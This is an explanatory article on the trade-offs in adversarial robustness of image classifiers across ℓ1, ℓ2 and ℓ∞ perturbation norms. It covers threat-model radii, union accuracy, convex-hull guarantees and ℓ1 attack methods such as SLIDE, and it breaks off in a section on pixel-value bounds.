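# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations

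## ℓp perturbations, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that carefully chosen changes, too faint for a person to see, could alter a network's prediction almost at will. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence, and described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

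*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual description of a small adversarial perturbation, in which the original x and the altered version x̃ look identical to a person and the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is tiny. There are several reasonable ways to measure that distance, and a model that withstands every small change under one measure may fail under another.

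### Three ways to measure a change

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the figures on this subject, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. Three norms measure its size:

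- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d².
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: the maximum of the |δᵢ|.

In an image of only four numbers, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.7, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. Spreading the same total change evenly, as (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), keeps the ℓ1 norm at 0.7 but lowers the ℓ2 norm to 0.35 and the ℓ∞ norm to 0.175. An attacker limited by the ℓ∞ norm does well to change every number a little, since changing a second number by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, every change adds its full size to the norm, so the attacker should change only the numbers the model is most sensitive to.

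A threat model is the set of perturbations that an attacker may use. Here it is an ℓp ball of radius ε, which contains all perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most ε. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the common radii for CIFAR-10 as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞. The radii differ so much because ℓ1 sums the absolute changes to the pixel values, ℓ2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ∞ takes only the largest absolute change. Three invented perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image illustrate what each radius allows.

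| Perturbation | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Within which ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values go from 0 to 1 (four black pixels turn white) | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | ℓ1 only |
| 20 values move by 0.08, the rest by 0.006 | 19.9 | 0.49 | 0.08 | ℓ2 only |
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | ℓ∞ only |

The ℓ1 ball allows large changes to a few pixels, the ℓ∞ ball allows small changes to every pixel, and the ℓ2 ball falls in between. The ℓ1 ball also contains small, even changes, but on CIFAR-10 a budget of 12 limits them to about 1/255 per value. Croce and Hein note that, in practice, ℓ1 attacks produce very sparse changes and leave most of the image unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) describes ℓ1 and ℓ2 as mixing the few-pixels and all-pixels strategies, and warns that perturbation sizes in these two norms vary strongly with image size. A radius that suits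 CIFAR-10 is therefore not equivalent to the same radius on larger images.

### Training against the worst perturbation

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images that an attack has chosen to raise its loss (the number that training tries to lower, large when the model gives the correct label a low probability). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min-max problem:

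$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the threat model. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on x. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed, but this would not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside S.

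Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the usual method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at the clean image or at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and takes a short step in a direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside it. The process then repeats from the new point. For ℓ∞, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. A pixel value that is already 7/255 above its original would reach 9/255 after another upward step, so the projection returns it to 8/255. The best step direction depends on the norm, and choosing it needs particular care for ℓ1.

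After the attack, training updates the weights as usual, but on the perturbed image instead of the clean one. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each weight update.

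The formula barely changes when it covers several norms at once. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replace S with the union of the balls, so the attacker may use any perturbation that fits in at least one of them. This makes the inner maximum harder to find. Researchers choose the radii so that no ball contains another. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, point out that the resulting set is not convex, so the midpoint between two permitted perturbations may be forbidden.

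### Counting what survives

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within a threat model. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and measured 56.1% accuracy after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack could lower it.

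(The same model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, so robustness had a cost even in one norm. These are figures from 2017. By 2020 a much larger network, trained with extra data, had reached 65.6% at the same radius.)

A model tested under several threat models has a robust accuracy for each, and these can be combined in two ways. Average accuracy is their mean. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every threat model. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define both in terms of error rates in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They think the average shows the trade-off between norms most clearly, but that the union is the more natural measure for security, because a real attacker can choose whichever perturbation works on a given image.

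Union accuracy can be lower than the model's accuracy under any single attack. Here is an invented test of ten images under three attacks, with ✓ where the model's answer stays correct.

| Image | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Survives all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | yes |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | yes |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | yes |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | no |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | no |
| 6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | no |
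| 7 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | no |
| 8 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | no |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | no |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | no |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **70%** | **50%** | **30%** |

The average accuracy is 60% and the lowest single-norm accuracy is 50%, but only three of the ten images survive all three attacks, so union accuracy is 30%. Images 7 and 9 survive the ℓ∞ attack but fall to another. As *S2O* (2026) notes, union accuracy cannot by definition exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, but it can be much lower. Here the three attacks succeed four, three and five times, and these twelve successes would be enough to hit each of the ten images at least once. Single-norm accuracies of 60%, 70% and 50% are thus compatible with any union accuracy from 0% to 50%, and a paper that reports only those three numbers leaves the most important one unknown.

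Croce and Hein (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 perturbations alone and measured robust accuracies of 27.3% in ℓ∞, 68.7% in ℓ2 and 25.3% in ℓ1. Its union accuracy was 20.9%, more than four points below its accuracy in the worst single norm. Its average accuracy over the three norms was 40.5%, almost twice the union accuracy.

Averages also make models look more robust than they are in the worst case in broader comparisons. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that robustness averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below ℓ∞ robustness alone, while worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below it. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. It found progress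 on average, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. That test is much harsher than one using three ℓp balls at fixed radii, so it provides only weak evidence about accuracy on the union of those balls.

*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) reports 39.65% union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs larger than CIFAR-10's, for a model with 73.58% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has the same 32-by-32 colour format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, union accuracy is 18.23%.

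### The no-trade-off benchmark

A union accuracy of 40% could mean that robustness in one norm conflicts with robustness in another, or only that the task is hard in each norm alone. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what a single model could reach if robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the others. Tramèr and Boneh set this benchmark by training a separate model against each norm and measuring its robust accuracy in that norm. A single model with no trade-off would match all of these accuracies. Its average accuracy would be their mean, and its union accuracy would at best be the lowest of them, reached only if the images that fail in the easier norms also fail in the hardest one.

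On CIFAR-10, the models trained against a single norm reached 71.0% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ (at a radius of 4/255, half the usual one) and 66.2% for ℓ1 (at 2000/255, about 7.8). A single model could therefore reach at most 66.2% union accuracy and (71.0 + 66.2)/2 = 68.6% average accuracy. The best model trained against both norms reached 61.1% and 64.1% respectively, which is 5.1 and 4.5 points below those limits.

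These levels are probably too high, at least in ℓ1, since Croce and Hein showed in 2021 that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness by using weak attacks. The same calculation can be repeated with later numbers. In 2022 Croce and Hein trained small networks with the same architecture at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, some against a single norm and some against all three. The second row below shows a model trained on the worst of the three perturbations for each image.

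| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, each in its own norm | 48.1% | 68.7% | 59.5% | 58.8% (at best) | 48.1% (at best) |
| One model trained against all three | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |

The single model is 4.1 points below the benchmark in union accuracy and 5.4 points below it in average accuracy. Most of the loss is in ℓ1 accuracy. Dai and colleagues score such comparisons with the competitiveness ratio, which divides a model's accuracy under each attack by that of the best model for that attack, then takes the mean or minimum of the results. The single model in the table has ratios of 95% in ℓ∞, 96% in ℓ2 and 82% in ℓ1, so its worst-case ratio is 82%.

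The benchmark depends on how well the separate models are trained, so a better method for training against one norm would raise it and make the same multi-norm model look worse. It also leaves out clean accuracy, which training against several norms may reduce. The single model above classified 80.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the model trained against ℓ∞ alone.

Combining the votes of separate models does not avoid the trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. An attacker can fool the ensemble by making one classifier so confidently wrong that its vote outweighs the other's.

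### Robust to what?

The conflict between norms comes from the features a classifier relies on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust to a specified set of perturbations if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in that set.

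Suppose that in one class of CIFAR-10-sized images a corner pixel is white, and in another class it is black. Images of the first class are also brighter throughout by 0.02. An ℓ1 attacker limited to a perturbation of size 12 can turn the corner pixel from white to black with a perturbation of size 3, but hiding the brightness difference would take one of size 3,072 × 0.02, or about 61. An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 8/255 can barely change the corner pixel but can shift every value by 0.031, more than enough to reverse the brightness difference. The pixel is therefore a robust feature under ℓ∞ and a fragile one under ℓ1, and the reverse is true of the brightness. A classifier trained against only one of these attackers would learn to rely on the feature that the other can destroy.

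Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple artificial task no classifier can do better than guessing against both kinds of perturbation. Natural images have many more than two features, and some may withstand both. It is therefore still an open question how much robustness to each norm a model must give up on natural images to gain robustness to the others.

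## Choosing which norms and radii to defend against

Whether robustness in one norm conflicts with robustness in another depends first on the radii. In the earlier example, an image's class shows both in a white or black corner pixel and in a brightness difference of 0.02. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 can turn a white corner pixel black, which uses 3 of that budget. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move the pixel only a third of the way. A classifier that checks whether the corner pixel is closer to white or to black is then correct under every permitted ℓ1 perturbation, and also under every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255. Reducing the ℓ1 budget therefore removes the conflict, even though the images and the ℓ∞ attacker stay the same.

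### When one ball contains another

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, because the largest change is one of the terms in the sum. The ℓ1 norm is at most d times the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of inputs, and it reaches this limit when every value changes by the same amount. This gives two cases in which one threat model is redundant:

- If ε1 ≤ ε∞, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so a model that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation also resists every ℓ1 perturbation.
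- If ε1 ≥ d·ε∞, the ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball, and the reverse holds.

Neither ball contains the other only if ε1 lies strictly between ε∞ and d·ε∞. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state the condition for any two norms with p < q:

$$\epsilon_q < \epsilon_p < d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\epsilon_q$$

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. With the usual ε∞ of 8/255 and ε2 of 0.5, the three pairs of norms give these limits:

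| Pair | Neither ball contains the other if | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 0.031 < ε1 < 96.4 | ε1 = 12 |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 0.031 < ε2 < 1.74 | ε2 = 0.5 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.5 < ε1 < 27.7 | ε1 = 12 |

The usual radii satisfy all three conditions. Going past a limit would remove the conflict because only one threat model would remain, but that model might be much harder to defend against than the original two. For example, a defender who raised ε1 to 96.4 would automatically get ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255, but would have to resist an attacker who can turn 32 black pixels white.

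Even when no ball contains another, the perturbations that attacks find may fall inside more than one. In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained models with PGD in each norm and checked which of the resulting perturbations also fell inside the other balls. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for ℓ1 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, none of the ℓ1 perturbations fell inside the ℓ∞ ball, even though most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies there, and none of the ℓ∞ perturbations fell inside the ℓ1 ball. On MNIST, every ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.3 also fell inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, although that ball doesn't contain the whole ℓ2 ball. On CIFAR-10, 16% of the ℓ2 perturbations fell inside the ℓ∞ ball. These results are for undefended models, and ℓ2 attacks on a model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks might well find different perturbations.

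### How much ℓ2 robustness comes free

A model that is robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations must also have some ℓ2 robustness, since small ℓ2 perturbations lie inside the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball. How much ℓ2 robustness can be guaranteed depends on the kind of classifier.

For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee extends only to the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that escapes both balls. Such a perturbation has to change at least one value by more than ε∞ and have a total change of more than ε1. The cheapest way to do this is to change one value by ε∞ and spread the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other d − 1 values, which gives an ℓ2 norm of

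$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

Robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 radii for ℓ1 (12) and ℓ∞ (8/255) guarantees robustness to ℓ2 perturbations only up to about 0.22, less than half of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For example, a perturbation that changes one input value by 0.031 and the other 3,071 by about 0.0039 each (roughly 1/255) reaches both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits, but its ℓ2 norm is only 0.218. Any larger multiple of it is outside both limits, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

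The guarantee is much stronger for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and picks a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. Its decision boundary is flat, so if two perturbed images both lie on the correct side, every point on the straight line between them does too. Robustness on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls therefore extends to their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both.

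The size of the ℓ2 ball that fits into this hull follows from the weights. Suppose that an image has a score of s, and call the weights w. An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the input with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε1 · max|wᵢ|. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input by ε∞ and lowers it by ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|. An ℓ2 attacker can lower it by ε2 · ‖w‖₂. (In each case the radius multiplies the dual norm of the weights. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.) If neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ attacker can change the sign of the score, then max|wᵢ| ≤ s/ε1 and Σ|wᵢ| ≤ s/ε∞. Hence

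$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i|w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}$$

The ℓ2 attacker needs a radius of at least s/‖w‖₂, which is therefore at least √(ε1·ε∞). For 12 and 8/255 this is 0.6136. The exact radius from Croce and Hein's theorem is slightly larger:

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. At the usual radii, ε1/ε∞ is 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so α is 0.5. The expression under the root is 382.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 382.25, and its square root is 19.55, so the ℓ2 radius is 12/19.55 = 0.614. (Croce and Hein's 2022 paper gives 0.6178, but its formula yields 0.614.) The worst case is a classifier with 382 equal weights, one weight half as large, and zeros elsewhere. Against this classifier, ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers are equally strong at radii of 12, 8/255 and 0.614,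 respectively.

The hull radius of 0.614 is larger than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the usual ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also resists the usual ℓ2 attacks. The hull radius doesn't depend on the input dimension d, whereas the union radius shrinks as images get larger. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein (2022) used radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. The hull radius there is almost exactly 2, the same as their ℓ2 radius. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the union alone would guarantee only about 0.66.

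Neural networks are not linear, so this guarantee does not hold for them in general. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are linear within each of many regions of the input space, and the theorem covers an image only if the image's region contains both balls. In 2022 Croce and Hein conjectured that the hull result would hold approximately for trained networks. Their method E-AT, which trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, relies on this conjecture.

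Croce and Hein tested the conjecture by fine-tuning a small CIFAR-10 network with several pairs of radii, from ε∞ = 16/255 with ε1 = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 with ε1 = 24. All the pairs had a hull radius of about 0.62, but the union radius ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The models had similar curves of robust accuracy against ℓ2 radius, whereas their ℓ2 robustness should have differed a lot if only the union mattered. They also found that in training on the worst of the three perturbations for each image, the ℓ2 perturbation was almost never the worst. These results support the conjecture on CIFAR-10, but only at radii where the hull covers the ℓ2 ball.

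*S2O*, a 2026 paper, reports union accuracy at such radii, with ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12. Here ε1/ε∞ is 1,530 and α is 0, so the hull radius is 12/√1530, or about 0.31. Some ℓ2 perturbations of size between 0.31 and 0.5 lie outside the hull, so even a linear classifier with perfect ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness could fail against them. The defender would have to train against ℓ2 directly.

At these radii the ℓ∞ ball is also redundant for images of CIFAR-10's size. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.43, which is less than the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ2 ball therefore contains every such perturbation, and union accuracy over all three norms equals union accuracy over ℓ1 and ℓ2. Any reported gap between the two would come from imperfect attacks.

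*S2O* also reports union accuracy at ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 1.5 and ε1 = 12. The hull radius is again 0.614, far below 1.5, so robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ does not cover this ℓ2 ball either. None of the balls contains another, but ε2 is close to 1.74, the radius at which the ℓ2 ball would contain the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ∞ perturbation can leave the ℓ2 ball only if it changes at least three quarters of the input values (2,287 of 3,072).

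### An attacker who mixes norms

In the union threat model, the attacker chooses one norm for each image. A real attacker can use part of the budget in one norm and part in another, for example by turning two black pixels white (half of an ℓ1 budget of 12) and shifting every remaining value by 4/255 (half of the ℓ∞ budget). The result lies outside both balls. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. The attacker picks a number β between 0 and 1, a perturbation r₁ from the first threat model and a perturbation r₂ from the second, and applies βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂.

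The weighted averages of a perturbation from one ℓp ball and a perturbation from another form the convex hull of the two balls' union. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains every ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5, so each of these is a weighted average of a permitted ℓ1 perturbation and a permitted ℓ∞ perturbation.

Against a linear classifier, mixing gains nothing. Suppose the classifier gives an image a positive score, which is correct, and let D be the most that any single perturbation from either ball can lower this score. Then w·r₁ ≥ −D and w·r₂ ≥ −D, so

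$$w\cdot\big(\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2\big) = \beta\,(w\cdot r_1) + (1-\beta)(w\cdot r_2) \;\ge\; -\beta D - (1-\beta) D = -D$$

The mixture lowers the score by at most D, and the better of the two pure attacks already lowers it by D. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to images with a negative score. Tramèr and Boneh note that the proof extends to models that are linear within the two balls around each image.

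For some models, robustness to an attacker who must choose between the norms does not extend to one who can mix them. Tramèr and Boneh construct an artificial task with one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label about 97.7% of the time, and at least 200 noisy features that each lean slightly towards the label. The attacker has an ℓ1 radius of 3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 3/√d, where d is the number of noisy features. One non-linear classifier, which adds the noisy features to the sign of the strong one, has at least 65% accuracy if the attacker must choose one norm. An attacker who mixes them can use a third of the ℓ1 radius to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius to cancel the lean in the noisy ones. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

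In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed perturbations on a CIFAR-10 model trained on the worse of an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation for each image. Their mixed attack updated the two parts of the perturbation in turn. Accuracy fell from 61.1% on the union to 58.0% under the mixed attack. They describe such mixtures as "no stronger than their union", which fits the theory for locally linear models, but 3.1 points is about 31 of the 1,000 images they tested. The mixed attack may have succeeded on some of these images only because it was another attempt at finding an adversarial example. It still seems safer to treat union accuracy as a slight overestimate of accuracy against an attacker who can mix the two.

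Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy much more. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, scaled both limits by β, and added ℓ∞ noise with the rest of the budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

The linear proof fails here because halving the permitted rotation doesn't halve the damage. Halving an ℓp perturbation halves its effect on a linear score, but a small shift may already move an important pixel to a position where the classifier gives it little weight, and a larger shift might do no more harm. The attacker can then use most of the ℓ∞ budget as well. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this makes the mixed attack strictly stronger even against some linear classifiers. Good union accuracy over several ℓp balls is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can also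 move or turn the image.

### Radii in the main studies

The table gives the radii for inputs scaled to [0,1]. The fifth column is the hull radius, calculated from the formula above, and the last column shows whether it is at least as large as the study's ℓ2 radius.

| Study and setting | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Hull radius in ℓ2 | ℓ2 ball covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh (2019), MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 1.74 | no |
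| Tramèr and Boneh (2019), CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | not used | 7.84 | 0.35 | – |
| Croce and Hein (2019), MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.32 | yes |
| Croce and Hein (2019), traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.22 | yes |
| Croce and Hein (2019), CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.13 | yes |
| Croce and Hein (2022), CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.61 | yes |
| Croce and Hein (2022), ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 2.00 | yes (just) |
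| *S2O* (2026), first setting | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.31 | no |
| *S2O* (2026), second setting | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.61 | no |

These differences rule out many direct comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, Tramèr and Boneh report 61.1% union accuracy, while Croce and Hein's 2022 model reaches 44.0%. But Tramèr and Boneh used half the ℓ∞ radius, about two thirds of the ℓ1 radius and no ℓ2 attack. They also used a larger network and a weaker ℓ1 attack, so the higher accuracy does not show that their model is better.

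The CIFAR-10 radii in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper are smaller still, at a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ radius (8/255), a fifth of the usual ℓ2 radius (0.5) and a sixth of the usual ℓ1 radius (12). That paper concerns certified defences, whose guarantees were hard to obtain at larger radii, so its figures are not comparable with results from adversarial training at the usual radii. The two *S2O* settings are not comparable with each other or with results at the usual radii.

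*Robust CurveMoE* reports union accuracies on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, so they can't be ranked against CIFAR-10 figures. Its margins over other methods in the same experiments are more informative than the accuracies themselves. It scores 3.0 and 3.8 points higher than multi steepest descent (MSD), the multi-norm training method of Maini and colleagues.

Croce and Hein (2022) avoid most of these problems in their comparison of training methods by retraining the earlier methods at the radii they had chosen instead of copying the published figures. For one method, they changed the ℓ1 radius to 12 and rescaled the attack's step size to match. *RAMP* (2024), another multi-norm training method, repeated its comparison with E-AT at ℓ1 radii of 6, 9, 12 and 15 and ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5. *RAMP* had the higher union accuracy at every radius tested when both methods were trained from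 scratch. Testing a range of radii matters because the geometry changes with them. With ε∞ at 8/255, an ℓ1 radius of 6 gives a hull radius of 0.43, so the hull no longer contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

### Fixing and reporting the radii

The defender should choose the radii before training, based on what an attacker could plausibly do to the inputs. It helps to translate each radius into a concrete change to an image of the right size. In a 224-by-224 image of about 50,000 pixels, an ℓ1 radius of 255 lets an attacker turn 85 black pixels white. Reusing the CIFAR-10 radius of 12 would allow only four.

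The next step is to check each pair of norms against the containment conditions. If one ball contains another, the defender can drop the smaller one from training. The results should state that it was redundant, because union accuracy over three norms sounds more impressive than over two, even when the third adds nothing.

The next step is to check whether √(ε1·ε∞) is at least ε2. In 2019 Croce and Hein took ε∞ and ε2 from earlier work and set ε1 so that √(ε1·ε∞) was slightly more than ε2. For ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 0.5, this rule requires an ℓ1 radius of about 8, which the usual 12 exceeds. For ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 1.5, it requires about 72. For ε∞ = 2/255 and ε2 = 0.5, it requires about 32, which is above the containment limit of 24.1, so no choice of ε1 between the limits would cover the ℓ2 ball. If the rule fails, training should include ℓ2 attacks. If it holds, leaving them out of training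 is reasonable, but the evaluation should still include them because the hull result is only a conjecture for networks.

A report of multi-norm robustness should give:

- every radius, with the scale and size of the inputs
- which norms the model trained on and which it only faced in testing
- robust accuracy in each norm as well as union accuracy, on the same test images
- results for competing methods retrained at the same radii
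- accuracy at a few radii on either side of the chosen ones, since a method can look good at one setting only.

If the attacker could combine perturbations, the evaluation should also include a mixed attack, particularly where rotations or shifts are possible.

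## Attacking a model in each norm without overestimating it

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the gap depends on the attack. PGD has a standard form in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but for years it had none in ℓ1. In 2021, Croce and Hein found overestimates of ℓ1 robust accuracy as large as 52 percentage points, for one published model.

### The best step in each norm

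Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small step v changes the loss by about g·v. At each iteration, the attacker wants the step of length α, measured in the threat model's norm, that maximizes g·v. Researchers call this the steepest-descent direction, even though the attack increases the loss.

- In ℓ∞, each vᵢ can be anything between −α and α, whatever the other values do. Each product gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ is α with the same sign as gᵢ, so the best step is α·sign(g).
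- In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·v ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂. The two sides are equal when v points the same way as g, so the best step is α·g/‖g‖₂.
- In ℓ1, g·v is at most max|gᵢ| · Σ|vᵢ|, which is α·max|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches this limit by spending all of α on the one input with the largest gradient.

For the gradient (3, −1, 2) and a step length of 1, this gives:

| Norm | Best step | Estimated rise in loss |
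|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 6 |
| ℓ2 | (0.80, −0.27, 0.53) | 3.74 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

The rise is always α times the dual norm of the gradient, just as the dual norm of the weights measured how far an attacker could move a linear classifier's score.

The ℓ1 step is the best one for a linear function, but it makes a poor attack because each iteration requires a full gradient computation and changes only one of the 3,072 input values. Each value can change by at most 1, so a ten-step attack cannot reach an ℓ1 distance of 12. The linear estimate is also least reliable for a large change to one value.

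### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh proposed a denser step in 2019, in an attack they named Sparse ℓ1 Descent, or SLIDE. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and find its largest components in absolute value, for example the top 1%.
2. Drop any component that cannot make progress because the pixel is already at 0 or 1 and the gradient points outwards.
3. Change all the remaining pixel values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the changes add up to the chosen step length.
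4. Project the total perturbation back onto the ℓ1 ball.

On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 values. Croce and Hein's settings for a radius of 12 give a step length of 3.06, so each of the 31 values moves by about 0.1. Tramèr and Boneh ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. With a suitable percentage, it raised the loss far more than the one-coordinate step.

SLIDE's weakness is that its results depend on the percentage of values it changes at each step. Croce and Hein tried five percentages, from 0.1% to 10%, on twelve CIFAR-10 models. The default of 1% worked best for eight models, 3% for three and 0.1% for one. A poor choice can greatly overestimate robustness. One model, trained against ℓ∞, kept 14.2% accuracy at 1% but 59.4% at 10%. Stronger attacks later reduced its accuracy to 4.9%.

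### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

Every value in an adversarial image must stay in [0,1], so the real threat model is the part of the ℓp ball that lies inside this box. In ℓ∞, the attacker can apply the radius and box limits in either order because both limit each value separately. In ℓ1, the order matters because all the pixels share one perturbation budget.

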